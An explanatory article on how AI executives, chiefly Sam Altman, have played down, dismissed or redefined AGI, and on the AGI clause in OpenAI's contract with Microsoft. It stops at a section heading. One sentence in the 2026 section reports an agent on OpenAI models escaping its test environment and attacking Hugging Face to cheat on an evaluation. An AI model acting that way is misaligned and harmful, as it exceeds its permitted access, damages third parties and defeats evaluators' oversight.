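# Why AI executives play down or redefine artificial general intelligence

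## What does AGI mean, and why would a company care whether it has arrived?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. "General" distinguishes it from narrow systems such as a chess program, which may beat every grandmaster but can only play chess. According to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, the physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 article and a few computer scientists popularised it in the early 2000s. It remained a specialist term until companies made AGI their goal and raised billions of dollars on the prospect of it. OpenAI also put the term into a contract with Microsoft.

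Since about 2024, some AI executives have played down AGI. They call the term useless or say AGI will change less than people expect. Some observers suspect the executives benefit from this, while others think the executives' views have become more sensible.

### The companies and their leaders

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is led by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, a co-founder. Microsoft, led by chief executive Satya Nadella, has been OpenAI's main corporate backer and received a 27% stake in the company in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). Dario Amodei, co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, dislikes the term AGI and has spoken of "powerful AI" instead.

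AGI is the stated reason OpenAI exists. Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever announced the organisation in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with $1 billion committed by donors. In the announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote of "human-level AI" rather than AGI, and of the need for a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. The term AGI came with the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles published in April 2018, which gives the organisation's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

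OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research, and in October 2025 turned it into a public benefit corporation, a company that must advance a stated mission as well as serve its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, as still in control. The wording of the mission has not changed throughout. So when an OpenAI executive calls AGI a meaningless term, the remark also applies to the mission statement that the whole structure is supposed to serve.

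### What the Charter's definition leaves open

In the Charter, the term AGI covers only "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more concrete than a comparison of minds because it concerns what systems do, not whether they understand or feel anything. The definition still leaves much room for dispute, mostly over the phrase "most economically valuable work".

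The word "most" in the Charter's definition could refer to jobs or to wages. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, of which 70 pay $40,000 a year and 30 pay $150,000. If a system outperforms people in only the 30 well-paid jobs, those account for 30% of the jobs but about 62% of the wages. The Charter's wording would allow someone counting wages to say that AGI has arrived, and someone counting jobs to say that it is a long way off.

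The value of different kinds of work also changes over time. If machines translate documents for almost nothing, the price of translation collapses, and translation becomes a smaller part of the economy while work that still needs people becomes a larger part. A system could therefore take over one occupation after another and never quite cover "most" of the valuable work at current prices, even though it would have passed that mark long before at 2018 prices. The Charter does not specify which prices to use, whether "outperform" means better, cheaper or faster, whether the human in the comparison is an average worker or the best specialist, or who decides if a system qualifies.

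Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, makes a more basic objection in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She argues that OpenAI's definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Care work and ethical judgement count for little under it. OpenAI has also used a second definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't refer to economic value. Johnson asks which humans it means, and what the systems are smarter at.

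These gaps began to matter in practice on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Brockman ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Reporters described the claim differently. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the company says Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said that the term AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler, 2026).

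Others were just as divided. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test on which Astra had scored very highly, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubted that it was, and offered to eat a hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Walsh's standard is stricter than the Charter's, because a system could fail at some children's tasks and still outperform people at most paid work. Neither Walsh's wager nor Brockman's praise for Astra's handling of spreadsheets and forms measures a share of the economy, as the Charter's definition would require.

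### Four ways of playing AGI down

An executive can play AGI down by saying it is far off, saying it will matter little, calling the term meaningless, or replacing it with another term or threshold. The usual replacement is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The quotations in this table are invented.

| Way of playing AGI down | Invented example | What would count against it |
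|---|---|---|
| It is far off | "We are decades from a machine that can do what people do." | Such a machine within a few years |
| It will matter little | "The week after it arrives, everyone will be back at the office." | Large and rapid changes in jobs, science or security |
| The term is meaningless | "Ask ten researchers what AGI is and you will hear ten answers." | A definition that specialists share and can test |
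| Something else is the real threshold | "AGI is yesterday's goal. Superintelligence is what counts." | Contracts, laws or plans that still depend on AGI |

Executives play down AGI in different ways, which can even conflict with each other. Saying that AGI is far off or that it will matter little is a forecast, which events can prove wrong. Saying that the term is meaningless is a claim about language, which may be true however fast the technology moves. An executive can also change the threshold without making any claim, simply by starting to talk about something else.

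At Davos in January 2024, Altman said in a conversation organised by Bloomberg that AGI could come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would change the world "much less than we all think". Shortly afterwards, sitting beside Nadella, he said that nobody agrees any more on what AGI means. VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI* reports both remarks. Giving an approximate date for something with no agreed definition is awkward but not a flat contradiction, since parents can say that a child will be grown up in a few years without agreeing on the day when adulthood begins.

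Altman made the second kind of remark again at the New York Times DealBook Summit later that year. McKay reports in *OpenAI's Altman* that Altman predicted AGI would arrive sooner than people anticipated and have less immediate effect on society. This plays down the importance of AGI while asserting that it is near. The remark might well have come from someone who wanted to keep an audience calm about something that was coming anyway, but it would not have come from someone who needed AGI to seem distant because a payment or a law depended on the date.

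A change of threshold is harder to pin down, because the evidence is often just a word count. The Charter uses "AGI" twelve times. *Our principles*, the longer statement that Altman published in April 2026, uses it twice and "superintelligence" once. The count alone shows only a change of emphasis, because one of those two uses of "AGI" restates the mission in full.

### What a motive can and cannot prove

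A person has an incentive to say something when saying it leaves them better off, whether or not it is true. People who notice an incentive often forget that the statement may still be true. The incentive is a reason to give the statement less weight, but not to believe the opposite.

Suppose executives know whether AGI will matter little, and a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. An executive with nothing at stake might say that AGI will matter little 80% of the time if that is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Hearing this executive say so should raise the listener's estimate from 50% to 80%. An executive whose business depends on a calm public might say the same thing 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Hearing it from this executive should raise the estimate only to about 53%. The incentive makes the statement very weak evidence, but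 the statement still doesn't lower the estimate below 50%, so the listener needs other evidence to conclude that AGI will matter a great deal.

By the same reasoning, a statement that goes against the speaker's interests deserves extra weight. If an executive admits something even though doing so would lose them money, the most likely explanation is that they believe it.

An executive with a strong motive to play down AGI may be lying, but may also sincerely believe what they say because it is convenient. They may also have always thought AGI a muddled idea, in which case learning from a lawyer that this view is useful would not make them insincere.

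Identifying a possible motive for Altman's change of tone on AGI in 2025 does not settle why it happened. In January, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer Altman was calling it "not a super-useful term". Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation and compared it to a cocaine salesman saying it is unclear whether cocaine is really a drug. Shay Boloor, a market strategist, called the wider move away from AGI talk "very healthy" because markets reward execution over vague promises. Goldman also gives weight to a more ordinary explanation, that GPT-5 disappointed people in August after talk of AGI had raised expectations OpenAI's products could not meet. All of these explanations could be partly right, and Altman's statement alone is not enough to tell which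 ones are.

The pattern across many statements can distinguish between the possible motives. If executives were responding to a contract, their statements should change when the contract changes. If they feared regulators, they should speak differently to legislators than to investors. If people without the supposed motive say the same thing in the same months, the motive explains less than it seemed to.

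### The motives, and the pull the other way

The most concrete possible reason is contractual. Until April 2026, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained an AGI clause, under which Microsoft's rights or payments would change once OpenAI reached AGI. The date was therefore worth money, and the two companies wanted different dates. OpenAI had also pledged in its Charter to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. The Charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a trigger. A company that has made such a pledge has some reason to doubt, at least in public, that a rival is that close.

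Regulation gives executives another motive to play down AGI. A legislator who believes that a firm is about to outperform people at most paid work has an obvious reason to step in, but less reason if the firm's leaders say the idea is too vague to discuss. Workers are another concern, because under the Charter's definition, announcing AGI means saying that machines are better than people at most of what people are paid to do. No employer, or company selling to employers, can say that lightly. Siegler, a technology writer who thought the Astra briefing flippant, also warned that proclaiming AGI would not help with a growing public backlash against AI.

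Executives also have strong reasons to talk AGI up. The promise of AGI helped OpenAI raise billions of dollars, its founders used the mission to appeal to "the best in the field", and its head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas". Any single statement therefore reflects a balance between these reasons and the reasons to talk AGI down, and an executive can do both at once by promoting the technology while dismissing the term. In the week of the Astra release, Altman told Axios (2026) to expect "much, much, much more capable models coming soon". A few days later, Information Age reported that he had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

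## What have AI leaders said to play AGI down?

In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, OpenAI published its plans for AGI, writing that the technology could "elevate humanity" and "give everyone incredible new capabilities". Almost two years later, Heath quoted those promises in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* to show how far Altman had retreated from them. Most of the executive remarks playing AGI down are Altman's.

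### Altman up to the end of 2024

The 2023 statement also described the first AGI as a point on a continuum, with progress likely to continue beyond it. OpenAI gave that idea little emphasis at the time, but Altman later relied on it.

In March 2024 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman when AGI would arrive. Altman replied that the question was badly formed, because people mean such different things by AGI, and that it made more sense to ask when a system would be able to do some particular thing (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He did expect "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade, possibly sooner. He also thought the road to AGI would be a "giant power struggle", which seems odd if the term is too vague to say when AGI will arrive.

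A few weeks after the Fridman interview, Altman told an audience at Stanford University that he did not care whether OpenAI burned through $500 million or $50 billion a year, so long as it could pay the bills on the way to AGI (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's Sam Altman doesn't care how much AGI will cost*). This is consistent with his refusal to say when AGI would arrive, but it shows that in the spring of 2024 he still described AGI as the goal of OpenAI's spending.

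The best-known remark came on December 4, 2024, when the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Altman on stage at the DealBook Summit. Altman guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think" and that "it will matter much less". He went on to make three more specific claims, which Heath sets out:

- Many of the safety concerns that OpenAI and others had raised "don't come at the AGI moment". After AGI, "the world mostly goes on in mostly the same way", with faster growth.
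- A long stretch of further progress separates AGI from superintelligence.
- Economic disruption will lag, because "there's a lot of inertia in society". Not much may change for a couple of years, "and then maybe a lot changes".

In Heath's reading, OpenAI's leaders now seemed to use "superintelligence" for what they used to call AGI, and "AGI" for something more modest. The 2023 statement complicates this a little, since it had already placed AGI on a continuum. The change was in the consequences they described. In 2023 OpenAI attached both the great benefits and the great dangers to AGI, but at DealBook Altman attached most of them to whatever comes later.

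Altman's other forecasts suggest how much later he expected the larger changes to come. In September 2024 he wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two thousand days from then is early 2030, and three thousand is the end of 2032. He had also teased that AGI might come as soon as 2025, which would put superintelligence five to seven years after a mild AGI. A listener who heard only "it will matter much less" might have been reassured, although Altman was forecasting enormous change within a decade.

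### 2025: a sloppy term, and a plan to build it

In a long Bloomberg interview published on January 5, 2025, Altman said that AGI had "become a very sloppy term". PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that he said this because, for each of the five levels on a scale OpenAI adopted in 2024, one could find people who would call it AGI. The levels run from chatbots through systems that reason, systems that act on a user's behalf and systems that invent things, up to AI that can do the work of a whole organisation.

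If Altman was right about that, people disagree greatly about what counts as AGI. Someone who put it at the bottom of the scale would have said in January 2025 that it had already arrived, because chatbots had been in public use since 2022. Nobody yet had a system that could run a company, so someone who put AGI at the top might have dated it to the 2030s. Altman hoped the levels would give a better idea of progress than asking whether a system "is" AGI.

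In the same interview, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025), Altman was asked how OpenAI had recruited so many leading researchers, often for less money than its rivals offered. He answered that "the pitch was just come build AGI". He explained that saying so in 2015 was close to heresy, so it put off 99% of people and attracted original thinkers. Although he complained that AGI had no clear meaning, Altman offered a rough test, which was whether an AI system can do what very skilled people in important jobs can do. He expected AGI to arrive during Donald Trump's term as president.

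Altman went further on his blog that month, writing that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. He also claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a qualifier that implies OpenAI had a settled understanding of AGI. According to a news article that Longterm Wiki reproduces, he said in the same post that OpenAI was beginning to turn its attention to superintelligence.

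Two weeks later, some followers took teasers from OpenAI staff as a sign that the company had secretly reached AGI. Altman told them to cut their expectations "100x", saying that OpenAI had not built AGI and was not about to release it (Fortune, 2025). This is one of the few times he told anyone that AGI was further off than they thought, but he was denying a rumour about the next month and did not withdraw the forecast on his blog.

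In August 2025, CNBC's *Squawk Box* asked Altman whether GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released to a lukewarm reception, moved the world closer to AGI. Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI … is 'not a super useful term'* (2025) quotes his reply: "I think it's not a super useful term." He complained that companies and individuals all used their own definitions. He objected to one of them, an AI that does a significant amount of the world's work, because the nature of work keeps changing. The same objection applies to the Charter's definition.

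Altman still used the term, though. That October, after OpenAI had announced a series of deals for data centres and chips, he explained to the analyst Ben Thompson what connected them. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, his answer begins with the goal of building "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence", as though the three were much the same.

### Has AGI already gone by?

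At the end of 2025, Altman suggested on the *Big Technology Podcast* that everyone stop arguing about AGI. "We never defined that," he said, and he proposed agreeing that it "kinda went whooshing by". Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes the passage at length. Altman said that AGI had not changed the world much, though it would in the long term, and that "okay, fine, we built AGIs". He seemed to be conceding a point to move the conversation along rather than making an announcement. He described the present as a "fuzzy period" in which some people thought AGI had arrived and others did not.

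He wanted to talk instead about superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could do a better job as president of the United States, chief executive of a major company or head of a very large laboratory than any person could, "even with the assistance of AI".

Those last words make the test much harder than it sounds. Suppose we could score how well a laboratory is run, and a human director scores 60 alone, an AI system scores 80 alone, and the director using the system scores 85. The system is far better than the unaided director but still fails Altman's test, because the director improves the result. It would pass only once human help no longer did so. In chess, for some years after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, a strong player using a computer could still beat a computer playing alone.

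Unlike the Charter's definition, Altman's identifies the human competitor, but it is no easier to apply. Nobody is likely to appoint a machine as president to test it, and people seldom agree on how well human presidents have done.

### Altman in 2026

In July 2026 the investor Patrick O'Shaughnessy interviewed Altman on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*. Huxiu's *Sam Altman谈Kimi发布、蒸馏与AI安全* (2026) lists whether AGI had already arrived among the subjects they discussed. *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account of the conversation by 龙, says Altman judged that AGI was very close and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model was near the threshold. In 2025 he had spoken of AGI as having already whooshed by.

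That same month Altman told the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity is the supposed point at which AI improves so quickly that nobody can foresee what follows. Fortune (2026) reported the remark alongside an incident from the previous week, in which an agent running on two OpenAI models had escaped its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Altman said that a decade earlier he and his colleagues had chatted about superintelligence over lunch without expecting to live to see it. He denied that the singularity meant the end of the world, but an executive who wanted only to calm the discussion would not have used the word.

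Altman was more cautious with the podcaster David Senra in August. Senra asked him about a prediction by Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online-shop company Shopify, that 2026 would be the year in which every business was up for grabs. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, Altman answered that the industry, himself included, had been too ambitious about timelines. This was his DealBook point about inertia again, now with twenty months of evidence behind it. He was talking about how fast AI would overturn existing companies, and did not address whether the models themselves were late.

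In August 2026 Altman again gave a date for AGI, telling TIME that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported in early September that OpenAI executives considered the company 80% of the way there, a figure that implies a defined endpoint.

The harshest remark came from Altman days after the TIME interview, in an episode of the *Sources* podcast that Heath, the reporter who had covered the DealBook interview, published on September 1. The episode's page, *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, lists "reaching AGI" among its subjects. Information Age quotes Altman as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". Headlines favoured the insult, but Altman did not use it to deny that AGI was near, and the same report quotes him hedging with "sort of" and "close, at least".

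In the same week that he dismissed the term "AGI" to an interviewer as irrelevant marketing, Altman used it to praise GPT-6 Astra at a preview for important customers. He said he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and added, as Axios reported, "That's a very AGI-like thing." Brockman, who had said in the spring that text models were "going to go to AGI" (interview in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*), went further than Altman on September 3 by welcoming reporters to "the AGI era".

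By the autumn, the conversation had largely moved on from AGI to superintelligence. At the end of October, Altman talked to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in an episode titled *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. The episode has eleven parts, on subjects from software bugs and mathematics to the price of computing, and none has AGI in its heading (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

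### Other leaders, and the move to superintelligence

Amodei's objection to the term predates most of Altman's and has come with a quite different message. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that he disliked "AGI" because it was imprecise and had gathered too much science fiction and hype. He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can work by itself on tasks that take days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at once. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He used "powerful AI" again in a second essay in January 2026.

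This is a more demanding standard than the Charter's, since a system could outperform ordinary people at most paid work and still fall well short of a Nobel laureate. Amodei still did not predict a later date. According to Goldman, he said that powerful AI could arrive by 2027 and bring great gains in health and prosperity if it did not end in catastrophe. He plays down the term "AGI" but promotes the technology about as strongly as anyone in the industry, so rejecting the term need not make the public any calmer.

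Meta went from talking about "general intelligence" to "superintelligence" in about eighteen months. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in January 2024 that the company would build general intelligence, but admitted that he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, treat that admission as typical and argue that the term is vague because vagueness suits the people who use it to raise money. By the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg had gathered Meta's AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs and published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. The new goal sounded bigger, but he still offered no testable definition.

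Masayoshi Son, whose investment company SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest backers, has also played AGI down in favour of a larger goal. At the White House in January 2025, where he, Altman and Trump were announcing the Stargate data-centre project, Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" but was "not the goal". He said the goal was artificial superintelligence. This is convenient for someone raising money, because investors who expect AGI soon may wonder what they will be paying for afterwards, and a larger target gives them a reason to keep investing.

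Microsoft's Nadella dismissed claims of AGI milestones as "benchmark hacking" in February 2025. The company also changed its language that autumn, after a new agreement with OpenAI left it free to pursue AGI on its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, named the aim as superintelligence designed to serve people. According to Windows Central, he also said Microsoft would abandon the work if it threatened humanity. The site Doocs, drawing on reporting by The Verge, says companies in general have changed their vocabulary but not their roadmaps.

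Some of this reflects an unplanned shift in what people mean by AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence. He defines generality as the range of tasks a system can do, regardless of how well it does them. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very good. By that measure, AGI arrived years ago, when models learned to use language. An executive who believes this has no reason to treat AGI as a major future event.

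Some AI leaders have kept a strict standard for AGI and think the term still means something. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has for years reserved it for a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have, which excludes models with obvious gaps. He nonetheless says that the world is on the verge of AGI and that society's lack of readiness keeps him up at night. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term and now heads the SingularityNET Foundation, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark.

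Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, changed his tone most abruptly. In April 2025 he predicted AGI within three to five years. By August, Goldman reports, he was writing in the New York Times that Silicon Valley should stop fixating on superhuman AI and build useful things. Schmidt no longer ran an AI company and had no contract that depended on AGI.

### Which way of playing AGI down did each speaker use?

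| When | Who and where | What the speaker said of AGI | Way of playing it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Altman, Lex Fridman's podcast | Asking when it will come is a badly formed question | Meaningless term |
| October 2024 | Amodei, essay | "Powerful AI" is a better name | Meaningless term; another term |
| December 2024 | Altman, DealBook | Near, but the big changes come later | Will matter little; another threshold |
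| January 2025 | Altman, Bloomberg | "Very sloppy term" | Meaningless term |
| January 2025 | Altman, blog | OpenAI knows how to build it and is looking beyond it | Another threshold |
| January 2025 | Son, White House | Very near, but not the goal | Another threshold |
| Summer 2025 | Zuckerberg, letter | The aim is "personal superintelligence" | Another threshold |
| August 2025 | Altman, CNBC | "Not a super useful term" | Meaningless term |
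| Late 2025 | Altman, *Big Technology* | It has gone by, and little changed | Will matter little; another threshold |
| Late 2025 | Suleyman, Microsoft | The aim is superintelligence that serves people | Another threshold |
| July 2026 | Altman, *Invest Like the Best* | Very close | None |
| August 2026 | Altman, TIME | An internal system by the end of the year | None |
| September 2026 | Altman, *Sources* | "Irrelevant marketing term" | Meaningless term |

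None of these speakers said that AGI was far off. Altman came closest when he told excited followers to lower their expectations in January 2025 and when he admitted to Senra that the industry's timelines had been too ambitious. In June 2026, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an article in Fortune, presented his forecast as the slower one because rivals were predicting an earlier date, but 2030 was less than four years away. Altman has publicly called AGI near, mild or undefined, sometimes all three within a few minutes, but seldom if ever distant.

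Altman's answers on whether AGI has already arrived are much less consistent. In late 2025 he was willing to say that OpenAI had built it. He then said it was very close in July 2026, a few months away in August, and "sort of" here in September. OpenAI's models improved a great deal over those months, so if he had been applying a fixed standard, he should have grown more confident that they met it. Instead, he became less confident and then wavered. This is some evidence for his own complaint that the term has no fixed meaning, at least as he uses it.

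Altman tended to call AGI a bad term when an interviewer wanted a date or a verdict from him: Fridman asked when it would come, CNBC asked whether GPT-5 had brought it closer, and Heath's interview dealt with whether OpenAI had reached it. He used the word freely when explaining how he had recruited researchers, why he would spend $50 billion a year, and what was special about a new product. This could be evasion, but it could equally be honest, since a vague word does far more harm in a yes-or-no answer than in a slogan. Until April 2026, saying that OpenAI had reached AGI would also have had consequences under its contract with Microsoft.

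## How did OpenAI's contract with Microsoft make AGI a trigger?

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, putting in $1 billion and becoming its only provider of cloud computing. They rewrote their agreement several times as Microsoft invested more. Under every version until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose something if OpenAI reached AGI, but the versions differed in what it would lose and who could decide that AGI had arrived.

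### 2019: a licence that stopped at AGI

In its announcement of the deal, OpenAI (2019) said its research needed a lot of money for computing power. Selling a product was the obvious way to raise it, but that would have changed what the organisation worked on, so OpenAI decided to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" instead, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Brockman told Fortune (2019) that week that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and that licensing was meant to pay for building AGI.

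Microsoft's licence covered everything short of AGI, so the contract had to define AGI. The announcement described a system expert in more subjects than any one person could master, like a tool combining the skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. The contract's definition was plainer, but it became public only in 2026, when the agreement was an exhibit in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes it: "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work".

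The contract used the Charter's definition of AGI but changed "systems" to "a system". On a strict reading, a collection of specialised programs that together outperformed people at most paid work could satisfy the Charter but not the contract. Otherwise the contract's definition had the same gaps as the Charter's, including whether "most" refers to jobs or wages.

OpenAI's board of directors could decide when a system met the definition of AGI. CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft* quoted OpenAI's website in November 2023: "The board determines when we've attained AGI." Such a system fell outside Microsoft's IP rights and the other commercial terms between the companies. If the board had found that a new model met the definition, Microsoft could have kept selling OpenAI's earlier models but would have had no right to the new one. GeekWire, which went through more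 than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit, describes a wider effect, in which a declaration would have cut Microsoft off from all future models. The difference matters because OpenAI would probably have kept releasing smaller, cheaper models after its first AGI, and Microsoft would have wanted those too.

Only the board could end the licence, so Microsoft kept its rights as long as the board did nothing. Musk's lawyers complained about this in an August 2024 filing, which HackerNoon reproduces. They suggested that an OpenAI project called Q* might be a striking example of AGI, and objected that the board had made no such finding.

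Microsoft seems to have accepted the clause because few people there expected it to matter. The technology news site The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations in 2019, when industry insiders regarded AGI as a fantasy. But according to Futurism, The Wall Street Journal's sources said some executives had never wanted the clause and considered it "arbitrary and unenforceable", but Microsoft agreed because it was so far behind in AI. Both accounts could be true, since people often sign a clause they think is badly written if they doubt it will ever come up.

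The emails GeekWire collected show that Microsoft was more worried about Google than about AGI. Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI". Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" when he looked at how far Microsoft trailed Google in training models. Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, expected Microsoft's real profit to come from selling cloud services to a successful OpenAI. If Hood was right, Microsoft could earn back its money long before any board declared AGI.

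The clause became riskier for Microsoft as it came to depend on OpenAI. By early 2023, Microsoft had invested about $13 billion and was building products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, on OpenAI's models. Nadella had already seen the risk in April 2022, when he wrote in an email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had bought the operating system for its personal computers from Microsoft in the early 1980s, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power. In May 2026, Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported.

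### 2023: a price tag for AGI

In the agreement that came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, the companies added a profit test known as "sufficient AGI". The public learned of it in December 2024, when The Information described documents OpenAI had given investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the key passage, which says OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" that its first backers, including Microsoft, were entitled to. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

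The $100 billion figure makes more sense as a measure of when investors had received what OpenAI promised them than as a measure of intelligence. Since 2019 OpenAI had capped each investor's profit, with anything above the cap going to its nonprofit. Microsoft's planning documents show how large these caps were. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, projected in a memo to the board that Microsoft would get a return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, about seven times the amount invested. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes this return as the company's goal. If Smith's projection and the $100 billion test counted profits in the same way, Microsoft's share made up most of the total.

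In a 2023 column that Willison quotes, Matt Levine imagined this arrangement ending with OpenAI's leaders handing the investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running a superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. The profit test fits this scenario well, because once OpenAI could pay its investors the maximum they were owed, it would have nothing more to give them.

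The profit test is an odd definition of AGI, though, because a system could pass it by doing one extremely profitable thing, such as trading shares. It would also exclude a system that could do everything a scientist does if OpenAI gave that system away.

The reported wording also did not specify how long a system could take to generate the $100 billion. A system that made $4 billion a year would need 25 years. The test concerned the ability to generate profits, so OpenAI would not have needed to earn them first. Microsoft could have countered an optimistic OpenAI forecast with a lower one. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, OpenAI was losing money and did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

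The threshold may have risen above $100 billion. GeekWire reports that a footnote in Smith's memo mentions a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which could roughly double Microsoft's return within four years ($92 billion × 1.2⁴ is about $191 billion). If the contract tied sufficient AGI to what investors were entitled to, as the passage in Willison suggests, the threshold would have risen with that amount.

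According to a July 2025 WIRED article, OpenAI's board could declare that the company had reached AGI. Microsoft had no say in the decision and could only go to court if it disagreed. A claim of sufficient AGI needed Microsoft's approval, which Microsoft could not unreasonably refuse. The contract also barred Microsoft from building AGI itself.

If AGI had been declared, Microsoft would have had no right to OpenAI's AGI and would not have been free to build its own. The second restriction made the clause much harsher, because a company that loses a supplier can normally make the product itself or buy it elsewhere.

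News accounts disagree about how the profit test related to the board's power. The Information reported that AGI would be achieved "only when" the systems could generate the profits. On that wording, the test was an extra condition that protected Microsoft, because the board of a loss-making company could not easily claim to meet it. WIRED described two tests with different rules for approval. The trial exhibit does not settle the disagreement, because the companies signed it in 2019, four years before they added the term "sufficient AGI".

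Accounts also differ on what Microsoft would have lost. The Decoder relays a claim by one of The Information's sources that Microsoft would have access until 2030 to whatever OpenAI developed, whether or not it counted as AGI. But The Information writes in its own article on the negotiations that the board could cut off that access by declaring AGI. OpenAI's website and GeekWire's reading of the court documents both support the account that the board could end Microsoft's access.

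### How the clause became a bargaining chip

By 2025 each company had a way to hurt the other, and OpenAI's was to declare AGI. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives had discussed doing so because of a coding agent that outperformed an advanced human programmer. The claim would have been weak under the contract's definition, since programming is only a small part of economically valuable work, but Microsoft would still have had to fight it in court.

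Microsoft could block OpenAI's restructuring. Under the 2019 partnership agreement, "Major Decisions" needed the approval of investors who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would abandon its capped-profit structure. It had also arranged financing led by SoftBank that depended on completing the change by the end of 2025, according to GeekWire. This gave OpenAI a deadline that Microsoft did not share.

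The negotiations took nearly a year. Fortune (2025) called them the main obstacle to the restructuring and judged that Microsoft appeared to have won significant concessions. The companies signed a memorandum in September and completed the deal on October 28, 2025. OpenAI got its new structure, while Microsoft got a 27% stake, a promise that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a much weaker AGI clause. The deal also removed the cap on Microsoft's returns, so Microsoft would benefit as a shareholder if AGI made OpenAI enormously valuable.

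### The terms of October 2025

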